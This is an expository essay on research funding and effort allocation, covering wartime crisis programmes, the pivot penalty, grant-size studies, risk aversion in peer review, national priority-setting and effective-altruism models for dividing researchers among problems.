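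There is very strong evidence that the crisis programmes relied on earlier work. Nobody could have planned an atomic bomb in 1935, and nobody could have designed an mRNA vaccine in a few weeks without decades of research. But much of the earlier work had a practical aim. British physicists built the cavity magnetron for radar, and the NIH, whose mission is to improve health, helped fund research behind Moderna's technology. Fission fits Bush's claim better, because the physicists who discovered it were trying to understand the atomic nucleus. His claim supports investing in research well before a crisis, but it is a weaker argument for leaving that research undirected.

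Wartime research also created new knowledge. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, examined all of OSRD's medical research contracts and found that research on the subjects it had supported grew quickly after the war, especially on new subjects. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, the increase lasted for decades, though it gradually shrank to about 60 per cent for new subjects and just under 20 per cent for existing ones. The wartime programmes also encouraged drug companies to adopt more scientific methods of finding drugs. Gross and Sampat call the medical results during the war mixed, so much of the benefit may have come after the emergency that justified the spending.

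They found a similar pattern in patents. Regions that did a lot of OSRD research, including the areas around Boston and what became Silicon Valley, produced more inventions for decades afterward and gained new companies and jobs. These effects don't seem to depend on how much government-funded patenting each region had after the war. Gross and Sampat therefore suspect that the early growth attracted more inventors and firms, which led to further growth.

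These findings weaken the idea that knowledge flows only from basic research to practical use, but they do not show that undirected research would have produced less. OSRD deliberately chose strong institutions and promising subjects, some of which would have grown anyway. Nor can anyone count the discoveries that scientists would have made between 1940 and 1945 if they had not been working on weapons. At the height of wartime secrecy, government orders kept more than half of the patent applications in some fields secret, and as many as 90 per cent in a few. Gross found that this discouraged firms from working in those fields and held back later inventions.

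### What it costs to change subject

Most of the researchers who turned to COVID-19 did so without a government plan. By April 2021 they had written more than 130,000 academic articles on the disease. This was an impressive response, but the number of articles is weak evidence of their quality or of how well people work outside their usual field.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured what happens when researchers pivot, or move away from the subjects of their earlier work. They studied about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. For each author of a paper, they compared the journals that the paper cited with those that the author had cited in the previous three years:

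pivot = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (|R_new| × |R_past|)

Here R_new lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and R_past does the same for the author's recent work. The pivot is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions and 1 if they have no journals in common. Suppose an author has been citing journals A and B equally often, and then writes a paper that cites A and C equally often. The fraction and the pivot are then both one half.

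Hill and colleagues found that 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of the papers furthest from it. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It appeared in 93 per cent of the 154 fields they examined and has grown over the past five decades.

Some of the gap could arise because people who make large pivots are less successful to begin with, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. A researcher's closest work was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be highly cited than the rest of their papers, while their most distant work was 1.8 points less likely. This leaves a gap of 3.9 points, about three-quarters of the original 5.2.

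Part of the penalty might also come from reputation, since newcomers are less well known to readers in the new field. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, the penalty was about 28 per cent smaller. Reputation therefore seems to matter, but lack of expertise probably matters more. Papers with large pivots tended to combine knowledge in unusual ways but made less use of the combinations that specialists had already found fruitful.

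Papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the most-cited 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent than among the most-cited 5 per cent. Judging by citations, a few exceptional discoveries did not make up for the many weak papers that came from such moves.

Hill and colleagues used COVID-19 to study researchers who changed subject because of an outside event. In 2020, the median pivot was 0.82 for papers on the disease and 0.60 for other papers. Larger pivots still went with a severe loss of impact. They also found a penalty when researchers had to change subject because earlier work they had built on turned out to be unreliable. These cases make it less likely that researchers do worse after pivoting only because they tend to pivot when they have run out of good ideas.

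### When a weaker paper is worth more

Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper that helps doctors treat a new disease may be worth far more than a better-cited paper on an old puzzle. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by also looking at patents. Patents were 43 per cent less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Patents that were themselves the largest pivots had a market value 29 per cent lower than those that were the smallest, judging by how share prices moved when the patent office granted them. The penalty therefore extends to some practical uses. But neither patents nor share prices capture the full value of, say, showing that a common treatment does not work.

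We can use the size of the penalty to estimate how much more important a new problem must be to justify a move. In the raw figures, the chance of writing a highly cited paper is 3.4 times as high for the closest work as for the most distant. Adding the changes within one person's work to the average of 5 per cent gives chances of about 7.1 and 3.2 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. If useful results become rarer at the same rate as highly cited ones, a researcher making the largest move should do more good by moving if a success on the new problem is worth at least two to three and a half times as much as one on the old. Some problems are worth far more than that. The calculation also assumes that the new problem isn't already crowded, which was doubtful for COVID-19 by the time thousands of others had joined.

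Moving to a new field may also hurt a researcher's results less as time passes. The main measure compares a paper with only the author's previous three years of work, so the papers of someone who settles in a new field soon stop counting as large pivots. Hill and colleagues found similar results when they compared each paper with all of the author's earlier work, but neither version tracks how people do in the years after a move. A loss on the first few papers could be reasonable to accept for thirty years of work on something more important.

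In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer also objected that the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and compared journals instead of fields. The reviewer added that the rewards might arrive at different times for different kinds of work. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they repeated the analysis with broader fields, so the objection about journals seems less serious. Timing is harder to settle, since some important papers go almost unnoticed for decades.

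FQxI's *Risky Business* reports the objection that some foundational work came from researchers who had changed direction. Francis Crick, for example, trained as a physicist. Such successes can occur even if there is a large average penalty for changing direction.

### Paying scientists to move

A funder who wants more scientists working on a problem must also attract them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to estimate how much money that takes. Some scientists already work close to the topic of a targeted NIH call, while others would have to change direction. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the topic's similarity to their earlier publications and the amount of money on offer.

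Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists had about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main estimate from an earlier draft of Myers's paper, which is that a funder has to offer about four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation. Myers's online appendix shows how small this change is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average one. The virologist would need four times as much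 expected funding to choose the average project over the close one.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A grant of $300,000 a year with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected value of $30,000 a year. Doubling both the grant and the chance raises this to $120,000. A funder can therefore attract people partly by offering a better chance of success, although this means supporting a larger share of applicants.

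The extra money isn't necessarily wasted, because scientists spend it on research. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the added cost. Sampat notes that grants from these calls did better than others on average, but the difference disappeared once Myers accounted for the scientists and their fields. The calls seem to have attracted better scientists without making individual scientists more productive. In an earlier study that Sampat worked on, grants from targeted calls were no more or less likely than others to lead to patents.

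These estimates are based on scientists who could ignore the call and continue their own work. OSRD recruited during a war, when many people wanted to help and the office could arrange for key staff to avoid the draft. A peacetime funder can expect to pay more to redirect researchers to the same extent. It may be cheaper to attract students who haven't yet chosen a field, but they take years to train. Hill and colleagues also found a substantial pivot penalty even among early-career researchers.

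### When concentration has worked

The projects to develop radar, penicillin, the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines all had goals that people could check, such as whether a radar set detected aircraft or a vaccine prevented disease. Researchers had already demonstrated the central effect in each case, even if nobody knew how to produce it on a large scale. When the work succeeded, an organisation was ready to manufacture the result and put it to use. This was fairly simple during the Second World War, because OSRD had only one customer, the military. When the War on Cancer began in 1971, it had no goal that was as easy to check, and its scientists still lacked a good account of how normal cells become cancerous.

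Funding rival approaches helped when nobody knew which one would work, as with penicillin and the atomic bomb, but it was not always necessary. The radar programme already had the magnetron, so there was less reason to fund several competing ways of generating microwaves. Most of the programme took place in a single building at MIT, where people working on different parts of the system could solve problems together.

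A handful of programmes can't show which of these conditions are essential. All the successes also had large budgets and unusual urgency, so we can't tell whether a clear goal and known science would have been enough without them. The malaria programme met most of the conditions and still delivered its drug too late. People also remember these efforts partly because they succeeded. Sampat mentions the Total Artificial Heart Program as another large targeted effort that has received little study, and there may be many disappointing programmes that few people have studied. Gross and Sampat warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against applying the lessons of the war too widely.

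The early history of the atomic bomb suggests one way to fund a problem that may not be ready for concentrated effort. In 1940 nobody knew how to separate enough uranium or which materials would sustain a chain reaction. Bush's committee began with modest university contracts to study these questions, an unusual amount of basic research for a wartime programme. It expanded the work to five large parallel efforts only in late 1941, when the results looked promising. Other funders can likewise pay for the missing science first and delay the expensive commitment until there is something to build.

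## Do funders get more by spreading money or by concentrating it?

Outside a crisis, a research agency divides a fixed budget among thousands of applicants each year. It can concentrate the money on a few people or on a few topics, and these are separate choices. An agency that gave 1,000 chemists equal grants to work on batteries would spread its money across people but concentrate it on one topic. An agency that gave $10 million each to ten scientists in ten different fields would do the opposite.

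Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish research funding goes heavily to a small elite of researchers and a very small set of topics. They suspect this happens partly because funders have overlapping priorities and don't coordinate. Most studies of whether concentrating funding produces better results look only at how it is divided among researchers, so they don't show whether a government should favour particular subjects.

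### Large grants and small ones

Grants have been growing in many countries. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average award in the largest programme of China's natural science foundation quadrupled between 2001 and 2020. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested whether larger grants bring proportionally larger results. They took 374 scientists with grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) and compared each person's funding over four years with the papers they published at about the same time. They assumed that

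I = a × F^b

where I is scientific impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants that they estimated from the data. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. If b is less than 1, impact grows more slowly than funding, which favours small grants, and if b is more than 1, large grants are better. They estimated b for four measures of impact:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
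|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

In animal biology, a scientist with twice as much funding as another published about 32 per cent more papers (2^0.40 ≈ 1.32). The result for total citations is less clear, because none of the three estimated exponents is statistically distinguishable from 1, the value at which citations rise in proportion to funding. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the variation between scientists on any measure.

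Supporters of large grants may care more about breakthroughs than total output, so Fortin and Currie compared well-funded scientists with random pairs of scientists who each had half as much funding. The well-funded scientist's best paper received 14 per cent fewer citations on average than the pair's best paper, and the pairs produced 20 per cent more highly cited papers. Scientists with the same funding differ so much in their results that splitting the money between two worked better than giving it all to one.

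Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, found falling returns on most measures among 12,720 researchers at Quebec universities. In natural sciences and engineering, the 20 best-funded people received on average 40 times as much funding as their colleagues but published only five times as many papers. The result for papers among the most-cited 10 per cent in that field was unstable. The estimate of b was 0.24 with everyone included, which favours small grants, but rose to 1.22, which favours large ones, when Mongeon and colleagues left out 60 unusual cases among 3,142 researchers. This result is a poor guide to policy because it depends on 2 per cent of the sample.

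Most of the wider research agrees with these studies. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, found 19 studies that compared grant size with performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, no clear benefit, or falling returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits but did not look for a threshold. The threshold varied greatly. At one NIH institute, extra money brought only modest gains above about $300,000 per laboratory, while at another, returns fell above about $4.5 million per grant. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. They also warn that the evidence comes mainly from North America and from biomedicine.

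Most of these studies count papers and citations, which may undervalue new ideas. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) examined 182,810 Japanese grants and instead counted "emerging keywords", the medical subject terms whose use was growing fastest at the time. Scientists with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but grants of less than 5 million yen (very roughly $50,000) produced the most keywords per yen.

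That comparison is biased towards small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues counted everything the lead scientist published in the six years after a grant began, whoever paid for it. A scientist who would have published the same papers anyway looks ten times as productive per yen with a grant of 1 million yen as with one of 10 million. They also left out papers by other team members, which probably understates what large grants produce, because larger grants tend to support more researchers.

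The Canadian studies have a similar weakness, because they did not separate the papers that a grant paid for from the scientist's other papers. Suppose every scientist publishes two papers a year without a grant and one more for each $50,000. A scientist with a $50,000 grant then publishes three papers, and one with $100,000 publishes four. Doubling the grant raises output by only a third, about what Fortin and Currie found in animal biology, even though the second $50,000 adds as many papers as the first. Their comparison with pairs of scientists has the same problem, because a pair also has two salaries and two sets of students.

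### Who gets the large grants

A funder needs to know what the same scientist would do with more or less money, but these graphs compare different scientists, some of whom do more expensive work. Suppose a theorist needs $50,000 a year to write two papers, while a colleague who keeps mice needs $200,000 to write two. Cutting the second grant to $50,000 would end the mouse research, even though the graphs would suggest that the extra $150,000 produced nothing. Fortin and Currie think that these cost differences are small among NSERC grants, because the council expects most applicants to have normal costs.

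Large grants may also go to people who have little time for research. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of the best-funded researchers were older people with important administrative jobs, including many deans and heads of department. Some may have lent their names to applications while their colleagues did the work. Their low output per dollar does not show that an active mid-career scientist would waste a large grant.

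Selection can also make large grants look better than they are. If panels give the most money to the best scientists, those scientists would have published more than others even with average grants. But spreading the money would then mean funding weaker scientists. In their review, Aagaard and colleagues cite Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz, who argue that scientists differ more in output than in funding, and therefore that funders already spread money too evenly. They also cite a Japanese study in which funding was more unequal than output.

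Fortin and Currie's best evidence avoids some of these problems because it follows the same people over time. Scientists whose NSERC funding rose over four years did not increase their output more than others did. Their later impact depended mainly on their earlier impact. Extra money might take longer than four years to show results, but this comparison is still a better reason to doubt large grants than the graphs are.

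### Equipment and teams

Some research is impossible without concentrated money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the examples of large telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases. If ten scientists each receive a separate $1 million grant, none of the grants is large enough to buy an $8 million instrument. The Canadian studies were unlikely to detect this benefit of concentration, because Mongeon and colleagues left out most infrastructure grants and Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a scientist had one. Their findings mainly concern running costs. A shared instrument can also support a broad range of research if scientists from many laboratories can use it.

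The case for large teams is weaker. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well, but reports no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. A grant that supports one person and a part-time assistant may therefore be too small, but even a group of eight is much smaller than a national research centre.

### Freedom to change course

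Funders also decide how long a grant lasts and whether its holder can abandon the original plan. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research organisation, typically appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It lets them change projects, reviews them leniently the first time, and funds those it doesn't renew for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

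*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied largely on the NIH. The HHMI scientists were already ahead, averaging 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The study therefore gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

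By the preferred estimate, appointment to HHMI raised a scientist's output by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier subjects. They published about 35 per cent more "flops", papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had written before.

The rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because anyone who publishes more papers will probably have more flops. Azoulay and colleagues found that total papers rose by about 25 per cent and flops by 31 to 37 per cent when both were estimated with the same weighting methods, so the share of papers that flopped rose by less than a tenth. By those methods, the number of papers in the top 1 per cent about doubled, which extra output alone cannot explain.

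The economists could match scientists only on what they could measure. HHMI's judges studied each candidate's plans in depth and may have recognised people who were about to do something bold. Comparing scientists with their own past controls for lasting differences in talent, but not for the judges' foresight. The two groups' results stayed close for about three years after the appointments and then diverged. That could mean that freedom takes time to improve results, or that the judges had picked scientists who were already about to do better work.

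HHMI also provided generous budgets, prestige and expert feedback, and its laboratories may have attracted better students. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that prestige had little effect, but they could not separate the effect of freedom from that of money. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, which is consistent with the studies of grant size. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that its costly reviews would work as well on a larger scale. A cleaner test would give equally qualified scientists the same money and choose by lot which of them could change projects freely.

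### Do funders avoid risk?

In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that project anyway, and it won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Scientists tell such stories to show that reviewers are too cautious, but the NIH did pay for Capecchi's work, and few people tell stories about scientists who ignored good advice and failed.

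There is better evidence in NIH records. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of NIH grant funding and asked which grants the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Very good or very bad results | 9.5 |
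| Work that overturned earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 |
| Move away from the scientist's earlier subjects | 6.9 |
| Difference from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 |

All four measures rely on what the scientists published, so reviewers may have been punishing failure more than risk. Either would discourage scientists from choosing risky projects in much the same way. A scientist whose laboratory could close after one failed grant has good reason to be cautious, whereas a funder with thousands of projects can absorb many failures. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78 per cent of scientists with money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, said they would change their research substantially if funders' demands did not constrain them.

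In *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that outside researchers cannot see the proposals the NIH rejects, and that most studies use novelty as a stand-in for risk. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. In another experiment, panel members lowered their scores after seeing a colleague's worse score, but did not raise them after seeing a better one. Azoulay and Greenblatt, by contrast, found that the NIH renewed novel work more often. Because a novel project can be safe, evidence about novelty does not reliably show how funders treat risk.

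Even if funders avoid risk, bolder choices would not necessarily benefit society. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since Hill and colleagues found that papers far from a scientist's earlier work are less successful on average. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty is too large. The penalty was larger in novel areas, where exploration is most likely to be useful, and among grants that the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from risky grants more often than papers from safe ones. The second finding suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. But the risky grants that the NIH renewed were probably the best of their kind, so we can infer little from their success about the ones it turned down.

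Stephan and Franzoni propose asking reviewers to estimate a project's chance of success and its value if it succeeds, then multiplying the two. A project with a 90 per cent chance of producing something worth 10 scores 9, while one with a 5 per cent chance of producing something worth 500 scores 25. The method would stop reviewers from rejecting a project only because it will probably fail. But it depends on guesses about rare successes, and panels have trouble ranking even ordinary proposals.

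Another remedy is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes. At the Villum Foundation in Denmark, about half of the proposals that received a golden ticket had scores too low to win funding otherwise. Nobody had run a randomised trial of golden tickets when Stephan and Franzoni wrote about them in 2023, so it was unclear whether the tickets led to better research.

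### When governments choose the topics

Ireland has concentrated research money on industrial priorities since the economic crash of 2008, and its researchers still disagree about whether this was wise (Asaf, 2026, *Has Ireland’s research prioritisation agenda gone too far again?*). In 2012 the government adopted 14 priority areas, including medical devices, food for health and marine renewable energy.

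Both sides can cite the tracing studies. Project Hindsight suggests that directed research reaches users sooner, while TRACES suggests that the harm from neglecting undirected research may take 20 years or more to appear. If so, any harm to Ireland may not be visible until the 2030s. The country's economic recovery doesn't show whether the priorities worked, because foreign companies contributed heavily to it and the crash also squeezed public budgets. Nobody knows how Irish science or industry would have done without the priorities.

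UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, instead divides its money into separate "buckets". Stian Westlake, who heads its council for economic and social research, said in an interview with Coe (2026), *We are a vital part of a nutritious breakfast*, that UKRI had always paid for curiosity-driven research but that the buckets now make this explicitly a distinct purpose. UKRI also supports applied research linked to the government's industrial strategy and helps companies to start and grow.

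Separate budgets make it harder to move money from undirected research to urgent priorities without anyone noticing. They also let a funder judge each kind of work by a suitable standard, so applicants who want to study algae don't have to promise new jobs. But they don't show how large each budget should be, and they don't guarantee breadth, since UKRI could spend its curiosity-driven budget on a few famous laboratories. When Coe asked why British productivity had stagnated while research spending rose, Westlake replied, "I don't have a strong research-based answer". His intuition was that things would have been worse without the spending, and that other obstacles, such as planning rules and access to finance, had held back growth.

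Topics can also shift without a single national plan. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, found that NSERC's total spending had grown since 2001 while the number of projects had fallen, especially after 2017. Funding mostly fell in the pure sciences and rose in engineering. In several branches of chemistry, money for partnerships with industry and other outside organisations rose while money for curiosity-driven grants stayed flat or fell, so funding in those fields became more directed. The study did not measure whether these changes produced better results.

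A proper test of priorities would compare similar fields that did and did not become priorities. For example, a government with 28 equally promising fields could choose 14 as priorities by lot. Researchers would have to follow all 28 for several decades and measure what the government wanted, such as better health or new industries, as well as papers. They would also need to count losses in the fields that received less money, the cost of moving scientists between subjects, and spillovers from one field to another. If payoffs are heavy-tailed, one great success could decide the comparison, so several countries would probably have to run the same experiment.

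## How should people who want to do the most good divide their effort?

Kitcher left open how many people should work on one problem rather than another. The obvious answer is to start with the most important.

The mathematician Richard Hamming put this view most bluntly. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he described joining the chemists at Bell Labs for lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of those they were working on. Then he asked why they were doing work that wasn't important and wasn't likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him at the table. One of them, Dave McCall, told Hamming months later that he had thought about the question all summer. McCall soon became head of his department, and Hamming said he never heard of the others again. This is weak evidence for choosing important problems,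 particularly since McCall had not changed his research.

Hamming counted a problem as important only if there was a way to attack it, however large its consequences. He said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the enormous rewards, because nobody had a way to attack them. In his view, great scientists keep a broad list of ten to twenty important problems in mind, and when they see a way into one, they drop everything else to concentrate on it. He was talking to people who wanted to do outstanding science, so by "important" he meant important to their field, not necessarily to human welfare.

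### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Its members apply a test like Hamming's to welfare. One version comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It defines three quantities. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into it. Together they give

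good done per extra person = scale × share solved by doubling ÷ people already working on it

Scale alone can be a misleading guide to which problem to work on. Cancer causes about 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7 per cent, but work on malaria could still do more good if it has far fewer researchers or if they can make faster progress. Problems can differ enormously in how neglected they are. By the same page's figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming. If the two were equal in scale and tractability, the next dollar would do at least 3,000 times as much good if spent on factory farming.

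Results like this depend on how broadly someone defines each problem. Malaria scores better than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health, so an advocate can improve a problem's score by defining it narrowly. Estimating tractability also requires a forecast about research, and grant reviewers' track records give little reason to trust precise forecasts of that kind.

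When 80,000 Hours added up its scores, some problems came out 10,000 times as pressing as others. It doesn't believe the gaps are that large, partly because work on a problem that seems unimportant may be useful in unexpected ways. It now estimates that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on more familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

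### Dividing 1,100 researchers

The test assumes that each doubling of effort brings the same benefit, meaning that returns are logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why this might be so. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about one year of work, ten that each take 10 years and ten that each take 100, and that the hard problems are worth no more than the easy ones. The easy batch takes 10 years of work, the middle batch 100 and the hard batch 1,000, so each tenfold increase in effort brings the same benefit.

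The logarithmic pattern doesn't require people to know which problems are easy. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled 200 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, with researchers dividing their effort equally among the unsolved ones. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the return on the next unit by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2 for a perfectly logarithmic pattern. Cotton-Barratt adds that records of drug approvals and of historical research progress fit the pattern.

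But he assumed that the benefits are not too heavy-tailed. If one discovery is worth far more than all the others combined, returns jump when somebody makes it. The returns a funder should expect beforehand can still be logarithmic in such fields. For example, if the great discovery is as likely to need between 10 and 100 years of work as between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of reaching it.

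Take the two diseases from the earlier example. A kills ten times as many people as B, and doubling the staff on either one cuts its deaths by 1 per cent. Write the total value as

V = w_A × ln(n_A) + w_B × ln(n_B)

where n is the number of people working on a disease and w is its weight, which combines scale and tractability. Here w_A is 10 and w_B is 1. One more person adds about w/n. If w/n were higher for one disease than for the other, moving somebody there would raise the total, so at the best split the two must be equal. That happens when people divide in proportion to the weights. Of 1,100 researchers, 1,000 should work on A and 100 on B.

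The same rule gives B almost nobody when the weights are very unequal. If A were 1,000 times as important, B would get one researcher out of 1,100. Even that one is partly an artefact of the formula, which treats leaving a problem unstaffed as infinitely bad because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In reality, research done for other reasons usually helps a little. If it does as much for each disease as 50 dedicated people would, n + 50 replaces n in the formula. With weights of 10 and 1, the best split is then 1,041 people on A and 59 on B. Under the same assumption, nobody should work on B if A is at least 23 times as important.

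The gain from spreading effort is also modest. With those 50 people's worth of outside help, moving 59 researchers from A to B is worth about as much as hiring 29 more for A. Diminishing returns therefore support spreading effort across problems of similar importance, but only weakly when one problem is ten times as important as another.

### Small groups and the rest of the world

Nobody assigns the world's researchers to problems, so anyone choosing a career or a grant starts from the existing distribution. One more person should go where w/n is highest. With 1,000 researchers already on A and only ten on B, as in the earlier example, B is ten times better for the next researcher. A community of 20 newcomers should all go to B. The world's portfolio would then be better balanced, even though all 20 would be working on the smaller problem.

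80,000 Hours uses this reasoning to explain why its recommendations look odd. It estimates that $1 billion to $2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics, about a 500th of what is spent on climate change. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does more good on pandemics as long as that problem has more than a 500th of the weight of climate change. 80,000 Hours says it would need a completely different list if everyone followed its advice.

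This reasoning fails when many people act on it at once. Suppose 200 newcomers each see that B is ten times the better choice, and all of them join it. B then has 210 people, and the next person to join adds less than half as much as they would on A. The best plan is to send 100 to each disease, which brings the totals to 1,100 for A and 110 for B. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this mistake single-player thinking, in which each person treats everyone else's choices as fixed. It recommends that members of a community list the best opportunities open to all of them, work out the ideal allocation of people, and then ask how each person can move the group towards it.

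This matters more in a small field whose workers come largely from one community. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions and under control, and that only tens work on many other risks from AI. A few hundred people taking the same advice could completely change the second figure but would barely affect global health.

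Some effective altruists think the movement relies too heavily on neglectedness. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that members prize neglectedness with "very little justification". A problem may have few researchers because experts have looked at it and found no way to make progress. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a possible example, since many scientists think it very hard to slow. A low tractability score should correct for this, but tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, and an error there can easily make a hopeless problem look promising. Returns may also rise at first as a tiny field grows. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* accepts that this sometimes happens when fewer than 100 people are working on an issue.

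### When people are not interchangeable

The 1,100 researchers in the example are identical, but real people are much better at some kinds of work than at others. 80,000 Hours thinks someone may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better. If an average person would do ten times as much good on problem A as on problem B, someone who would be 20 times as productive on B should choose B.

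The figure of 100 is close to an upper limit. On the 80,000 Hours scale, it is the difference between a person who couldn't be motivated to work in a field and one who could become a world leader in it, and few people face that choice. The pivot penalty suggests a factor of about two to three and a half for established researchers who make the largest moves. Most problems also need many kinds of work, so a person who dislikes laboratories can still work on malaria as an economist or a logistics manager.

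Fit is therefore a good reason for a community to spread out, because its members have different talents. It also gives an individual a reason to prefer one of several promising problems, though it can outweigh a tenfold difference in importance much more easily than a thousandfold one. In the model, spreading out according to fit doesn't reduce the good done, unlike sending people to a less important problem for the sake of balance.

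### Learning which problem is largest

People who investigate an unfamiliar problem may discover that it deserves much more attention. Such a discovery is more valuable in a larger group because more people can act on it.

Suppose that a year of work on the current top problem is worth 1. A neglected problem has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 10 per year of work and is otherwise worthless, and ten years of investigation would show which is true. Someone who worked on the neglected problem without investigating first would expect 0.5 a year, half as much as on the top problem. A community with 1,000 working years that investigates first has 990 left and can expect 0.05 × 9,900 + 0.95 × 990, or about 1,436, compared with 1,000 if it never investigates. Even if people who switched were only half as productive, the figure would be about 1,190. A lone researcher with 20 years left would expect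 to achieve less by investigating first, because the remaining ten years would be worth 14.5 on average, compared with 20 from staying on the top problem.

The example assumes that the investigation gives a clear answer and that people will switch problems in response, but neither is guaranteed. The history of optogenetics suggests that the value of some early work becomes clear only decades later, and a community committed to one problem may not want to hear that another is larger.

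*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* argues that effective altruists do far too little of this work. Its writer, who had run the movement's London community, gave its research on how to compare problems 14 marks out of 50. The lowest score, zero, was for research on how priorities would change under different moral values. The essay warns of a community that can see only the few causes it started with. Some of the capacity for this research has since been lost. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which helped 80,000 Hours develop its test, closed in July 2025. 80,000 Hours itself decided in April 2025 to focus on helping the world through the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems and says its views on them will probably go out of date.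 That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes the organisation less likely to notice if a problem outside AI deserves top priority.

### If the top priority is wrong

Doubt about the ranking can justify spreading effort more broadly, even if nobody expects to resolve that doubt. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the ranking is reversed and B has the weight of 10. The expected weights are then 9.1 for A and 1.9 for B, and the best split of 1,100 people is 910 for A and 190 for B, which is nearly double B's original share.

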